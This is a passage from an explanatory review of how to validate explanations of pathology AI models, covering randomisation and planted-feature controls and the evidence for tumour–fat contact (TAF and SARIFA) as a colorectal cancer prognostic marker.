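A change in the score is hard to interpret unless we know how much an arbitrary edit would change it. In the example with plain averaging, removing a random 10 per cent of 2,000 patches would typically change the score by less than 0.01, compared with 0.2 for removing the high-risk cluster. For the recurrence models, the search found 120 patches that raised the predicted risk in every slide that received them. The right comparison is with adding 120 random patches from the same high-risk slides, because these might raise the prediction too.

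Random directions are often too easy a control. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with β, so deleting it barely changes the score. Almost any direction derived from real tissue would look important by comparison. Stricter controls use directions derived from random groups of real patches, like the random pictures in TCAV, or from tissue features that vary as much as the tested concept but should not matter. *SCALE* controls for location by making the same edit in randomly chosen patches. Editing patches chosen by attention worked at least as well as editing random ones in all nine cases. Editing the same patches towards an unrelated concept would similarly test the choice of concept.

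Another control is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmap methods produced nearly the same picture for a trained network and a randomised one, so those heatmaps could not be showing what the network had learned. Innani and colleagues list randomisation among six criteria for evaluating explanations.

For a prognostic model, the analyst can randomise the layers after the embeddings, or shuffle the survival times among patients and retrain the model. If the model takes a plain average of its patch scores, a randomised version does too, so tissue clusters could also explain much of the randomised model's variance. The concepts that raise or lower the score should differ between the trained model and many randomised ones.

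The most direct control for an explanation method is a model trained to rely on a known feature. Kim and colleagues used captions in photographs as the feature. In the first HIPPO study, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square to every slide without metastases, imitating a pathologist's pen mark, and trained a detector on the altered slides. It classified every test slide correctly. Its attention was high on the tumours, so a heatmap would have looked reassuring, but removing the tumours did not change its predictions.

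HIPPO's result about the tumours was therefore correct. The search for influential patches was less informative because the detector classified slides as positive when they contained no blue, and no patch in those slides could show this. Adding a blue square to a slide with tumour would test the effect of the planted feature directly.

Planted features can also be used to compare explanation methods. *CAR-MIL* (2026) reports such a comparison on synthetic data in which the informative items were known. Attention from a model trained with an additional counterfactual objective identified these items better than ordinary attention or a perturbation-based explanation did, so changing the input does not always give the best explanation. A perfectly reliable blue mark is an easy case. For prognosis, a more realistic test would place the mark on 70 per cent of the slides from patients who died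 early and 30 per cent of the others.

### The model's score and the patient's outcome

All these tests measure effects on the model's score, not on the disease. The distinction is easy to miss when the feature is biologically plausible. Innani and colleagues separate causal validity from whether an explanation makes clinical sense. An explanation can be causally valid without making clinical sense, or the reverse.

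Kaczmarzyk and colleagues copied lymphocyte patches partly to imitate lifileucel, a melanoma treatment in which a patient's tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes are grown in a laboratory and returned to the patient. In 18 per cent of the high-risk slides, a hundredfold increase in these patches cut the predicted risk by more than half. They stress that this does not estimate how well the treatment works. The model learned from patients whose lymphocytes had entered the tumour naturally, perhaps because their immune systems were already responding well, so adding lymphocytes by treatment may not have the same effect on survival. The model's C-index of 0.557 also gives little reason to trust its predictions, even for untreated patients. Evidence about the treatment comes from patients who received it, and in a phase II trial, more than 30 per cent of them responded.

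## From a discovered feature to one that pathologists can score

A feature found by clustering becomes clinically useful if pathologists can recognise it without the model and it predicts new patients' outcomes. Researchers have tested both for the tumour adipose feature (TAF), the cluster of tumour cells next to fat that had the highest patch scores in the colorectal study.

### Learning to recognise TAF

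Wulczyn and colleagues first tested whether people could learn to recognise the TAF. Five members of their team, two of them anatomic pathologists, studied 50 patches from the TAF cluster, 25 nearest its centre and 25 chosen at random. They then practised on 50 more patches and saw the algorithm's answers afterwards. The test used 200 new patches, half drawn at random from the TAF cluster and half from all other clusters. The two pathologists agreed with the algorithm on 87.0 and 90.5 per cent of the patches, and the other three readers on 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 per cent.

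A "correct" answer was one that matched the clustering algorithm's label, so the pathologists' lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that they judged the tissue less well. They differed from the algorithm on 26 and 19 patches but from each other on only 13, so they must both have contradicted the algorithm on the same 16 patches. They had apparently learned a shared idea of TAF that differed slightly from the cluster.

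Real slides would be harder, because TAF is much rarer there than in a test where it makes up half the patches. Suppose one patch in 100 is TAF and a reader correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind. Out of 10,000 patches, the reader would mark 90 of the 100 TAF patches and 990 of the others, so only one marked patch in twelve would be TAF. A doctor who judges a whole slide can ignore isolated patches, but a separate test was needed to measure how reliably doctors do this.

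The amount of TAF counted by the algorithm predicts five-year survival almost as well as the full model does. The table gives the AUCs that Wulczyn and colleagues report for each stage and for both together.

| Patients | TAF, first validation set | Model, first validation set | TAF, second validation set | Model, second validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.663 |
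| Stage III | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.682 | 0.655 |
| Both stages | 0.661 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.686 |

The confidence intervals for TAF and the model overlap in every row.

### Does TAF only measure depth?

Most of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscular wall, so a tumour surrounded by fat has usually grown through the wall. Pathologists already record how deeply a tumour has grown as the T category. T3 means the tumour has grown through the muscle into the tissue beyond, and T4 means it has grown further. Since deeper tumours have a worse prognosis, TAF might add no prognostic information beyond the T category.

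To check this, Wulczyn and colleagues repeated the survival analysis using only patients with T3 tumours. Both the amount of TAF and the model's score were still significantly associated with survival. The T category can't explain these associations, because it was the same for every patient in the analysis. The stage II results support the same conclusion, since TAF still had some predictive value among these tumours, which are all T3 or T4.

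However, T3 includes both tumours that have grown just past the muscle and tumours that extend well into the fat. The deeper ones have more opportunity to touch fat, so depth could still explain part of the association.

Wulczyn and colleagues suggest several other reasons why TAF might matter. Fat cells near a tumour may help it grow, as researchers have proposed for other cancers. Fat in the bowel wall may itself be a bad sign, perhaps because of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease. Or the tumour's ragged edge may matter rather than the fat.

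### Scoring whole cases under a microscope

In the next test, pathologists scored TAF without an algorithm. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) covered 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer from a University of Milano-Bicocca hospital in Monza, Italy. Two gastrointestinal pathologists first discussed example images and practised on other cases from the hospital. They then examined all the tumour slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each pathologist scored every patient's TAF as absent, unifocal (one area), multifocal (several areas) or widespread. They settled disagreements by reviewing the slides together.

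The results below are hazard ratios comparing patients with no TAF to the other groups, adjusted for stage, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, at any given time, patients with the feature die at 1.5 times the rate of the comparison group.

| TAF score | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
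| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread TAF was associated with a higher risk. After four years, 46 per cent of the patients with widespread TAF were alive, compared with 69 per cent of the other patients. L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as dependent on quantity, but the estimates look more like a threshold. The two middle groups included only 57 patients, too few to tell which description is right.

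The main planned analysis used a lower threshold, counting TAF as present if it was multifocal or widespread. This gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 (1.07–2.25) for death from any cause. For death from the cancer, the hazard ratio was 1.86, but the interval (0.95–3.62) included 1. The hospital's records linked only 36 of the 123 deaths to the cancer, and L'Imperio and colleagues warn that the records may have missed some cancer deaths. A new study that set the threshold at widespread TAF in advance would provide stronger evidence.

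Adjusting further for age, sex, grade, tumour type, vessel invasion and location in the bowel barely changed the results for widespread TAF (1.79 and 2.19). These adjustments did not include T category, which describes how deeply the tumour has grown, and stages II and III differ in lymph node involvement, not depth. L'Imperio and colleagues argue that TAF is not just a sign of depth, because it occurred and predicted survival across T categories.

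The pathologists initially gave the same one of the four scores to 72 per cent of patients. On whether TAF was widespread, they agreed for 90 per cent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since most patients did not have widespread TAF. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 68 per cent. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for vessel invasion on standard slides and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, both of which pathologists already use. TAF therefore seems reproducible enough to be practical, but the comparison favours it because the two pathologists came from the same hospital and had practised together. The hazard ratios are based on their agreed scores, and a pathologist working alone elsewhere would probably be less consistent.

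The patients, hospital and readers were new, but the research team was not entirely independent. It included several people from the 2021 study, and Google, where many of them worked, partly funded the research.

### A similar feature found without a model

In 2021, the same year as the colorectal study, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar feature that they had noticed under the microscope. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at even one place along its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, the five-cell minimum distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding, which involves groups of up to four cells.

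Members of both teams then worked together to compare the features. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) looked for SARIFA in the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published.

| Patches from the 2021 study | Patches with SARIFA |
|---|---|
| TAF, nearest the cluster's centre | 25 of 25 |
| TAF, random examples | 16 of 25 |
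| TAF, practice round | 13 of 25 |
| TAF, final test | 63 of 100 |
| Other clusters | 0 of 125 |

Of all the TAF patches, 67 per cent showed SARIFA. The two groups of random patches give a fairer estimate of 63 per cent, because the total includes the 25 most typical patches. The large difference between typical and random patches supports the earlier concern about naming a cluster from the patches nearest its centre, since anyone who saw only those would conclude that TAF always involves direct contact.

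In many of the remaining TAF patches, a thin layer of stroma or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In others, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat. A few showed inflamed fat or nerve tissue that merely resembled tumour cells.

Reitsam and colleagues also examined 207 colorectal tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They counted all 69 SARIFA-positive tumours as having TAF, because direct contact is also close proximity. Among the 138 patients with SARIFA-negative tumours, survival did not differ significantly between the 45 whose tumours had TAF and the 93 whose tumours did not. They take this as a sign that direct contact is what matters.

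This is possible, but the test was weak because it was small and counted any amount of TAF as present, whereas in Monza only widespread TAF was associated with a higher risk. Most tumours in the collection also had just one slide, which makes the extent of TAF hard to judge.

The gene-expression results have a similar limitation. Reitsam and colleagues compared gene activity between tumours with and without TAF in 196 of these cases. FABP4 and CD36, two genes involved in handling fatty acids, were about 4.6 and 3.8 times as active in tumours with TAF. Patients with high activity of either gene tended to have worse outcomes. The Augsburg group had previously found higher activity of both genes in SARIFA-positive tumours. These results fit the idea that tumour cells use fat from their surroundings as fuel.

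However, the measurements came from tissue samples containing many kinds of cells. Fat cells have high activity of both genes, so a sample with more fat would give the same result even if the tumour cells had not changed. Reitsam and colleagues recommend measuring gene activity separately at each location in the tissue, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Some of the similarity between TAF and SARIFA is also expected, because the SARIFA-positive tumours make up about three fifths of the tumours with TAF.

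The agreement between the two discoveries is more persuasive as evidence about prognosis. One group started from a model's scores and the other from a microscope, and both arrived at tumour cells close to fat. TAF is therefore unlikely to predict survival only because of a quirk of the clustering or of the slides from Graz. Reitsam and colleagues mention another model, which predicts spread to the lymph nodes and led to a related feature, fat with inflammatory cells and occasional tumour cells. They also cite a model in which connective tissue, rather than fat, seemed to matter most.

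### Evidence from larger studies

The larger studies since then have scored SARIFA, not TAF. Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues published the first validation by an independent team, using two groups of Finnish patients (*Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, 2025). Foersch, Harb and colleagues studied patients from three German hospitals (*Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, 2025). Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues used data from a long-running Dutch study (*Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer*, 2025). The table shows hazard ratios for death from the cancer, before and after adjustment for other prognostic factors.

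| Patients | Number | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, first group | 1,063 | 3.56 | 1.75 (1.35–2.25) |
| Finland, second group | 771 | 3.72 | 2.09 (1.43–3.05) |
| Germany, T3 and T4 only | 1,298 | 3.72 | 1.73 (1.37–2.19) |
| Netherlands | 1,726 | 2.76 | 1.59 (1.35–1.87) |

These results agree closely. Adjustment removes roughly half of the association on the logarithmic scale used in Cox regression, so SARIFA overlaps a good deal with what pathologists already record, but the remaining association may reflect new information.

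Two recent meta-analyses also link SARIFA to worse survival. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven groups with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer. Two of the four researchers are from Augsburg, and all the included studies were retrospective. *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (Lao, Tian and Guan, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.48 (1.37–1.61) for death from any cause in colorectal cancer. Lao, Tian and Guan, who were not involved in developing SARIFA, rate the certainty of the survival evidence across all the cancers they studied as moderate. The two analyses share many patients, so they are not independent confirmation.

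The larger studies also help clarify the role of tumour depth. In the first Finnish group, 320 of the 326 SARIFA-positive tumours touched fat outside the muscular wall, so SARIFA does depend on the tumour growing that far. But it still predicted survival when Foersch and colleagues analysed T3 and T4 tumours separately. Tapiainen and colleagues measured how many millimetres each T3 or T4 tumour in this group had grown beyond the muscle, and found that SARIFA-positive tumours had grown significantly deeper. Their survival models did not include this measurement, so depth within a T category could still explain some of the added risk.

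SARIFA also seems easier to score than TAF. Mean kappa was 0.80 among eight Finnish readers (three pathologists and five researchers) and 0.92 between two German pathologists. The patients and tasks differed from those in Monza, but SARIFA is plausibly easier because readers decide whether tumor cells touch fat cells, while the definition of TAF doesn't specify how close to the fat the tumor cells have to be. A cluster comes with no written rule, so someone has to choose one before pathologists can score it.

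Among Dutch patients with SARIFA-positive tumours, those who received additional therapy after surgery died of the cancer at 0.59 times the rate of those who had surgery alone. Patients with SARIFA-negative tumours showed no such benefit. If SARIFA does identify who benefits from additional therapy, it could help doctors decide whom to treat, which matters more to patients than a better forecast. But the treatments were not randomised, and doctors may have chosen fitter patients for additional therapy, so the finding needs confirmation in a randomised trial.

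For now, pathologists who want to use contact between tumour and fat as a prognostic sign have much better evidence for SARIFA than for TAF. This makes the case for concept discovery more modest, because people found SARIFA by looking through a microscope. Still, clustering found TAF without anyone specifying fat in advance, and it could also find features that nobody has noticed.

### Validating a biomarker and validating an explanation

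None of the later studies ran the colorectal model. The pathologists in Monza would have obtained the same hazard ratios if they had thought of TAF themselves. Their results are evidence that TAF is a biomarker, a measurable sign that predicts outcome, but they cannot show what the model uses to compute its score.

In the 2021 study, the patient's age was a useful prognostic sign but explained almost nothing about the model. Each additional decade multiplied the risk of dying from the cancer by 1.14 in the first validation set and 1.31 in the second, after adjustment for the model's score and other factors. But in the regression of the score on clinical variables, a decade of age changed the score by less than 0.07 standard deviations in either set.

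A feature can also explain a model's predictions without having anything to do with disease. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square to slides without metastases, and the square largely explained their detector's predictions.

TAF could have been the right explanation of the model even if it had not predicted survival in Monza. Hospitals would then have had a reason to distrust the model, because its scores would depend on a sign that did not predict survival elsewhere. TAF did predict survival in Monza, but that does not make the model safe to use there, since the model may respond to something else in the same patches.

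The patch scores show that TAF patches raise a patient's score, but not whether the model responds to the fat, the direct contact or the ragged edge.

In the 2024 comparison, 79 of the 125 random TAF patches show direct contact between tumour and fat, and 46 do not. A simple check would be to compare the model's average scores for these two groups. If the scores were similar, direct contact would probably have little effect on the model's output, even if it matters a great deal for the patient. If patches with contact scored higher, the next step would be to edit the images to test whether contact itself raises the score, since those patches might also contain more tumour or less scar tissue.
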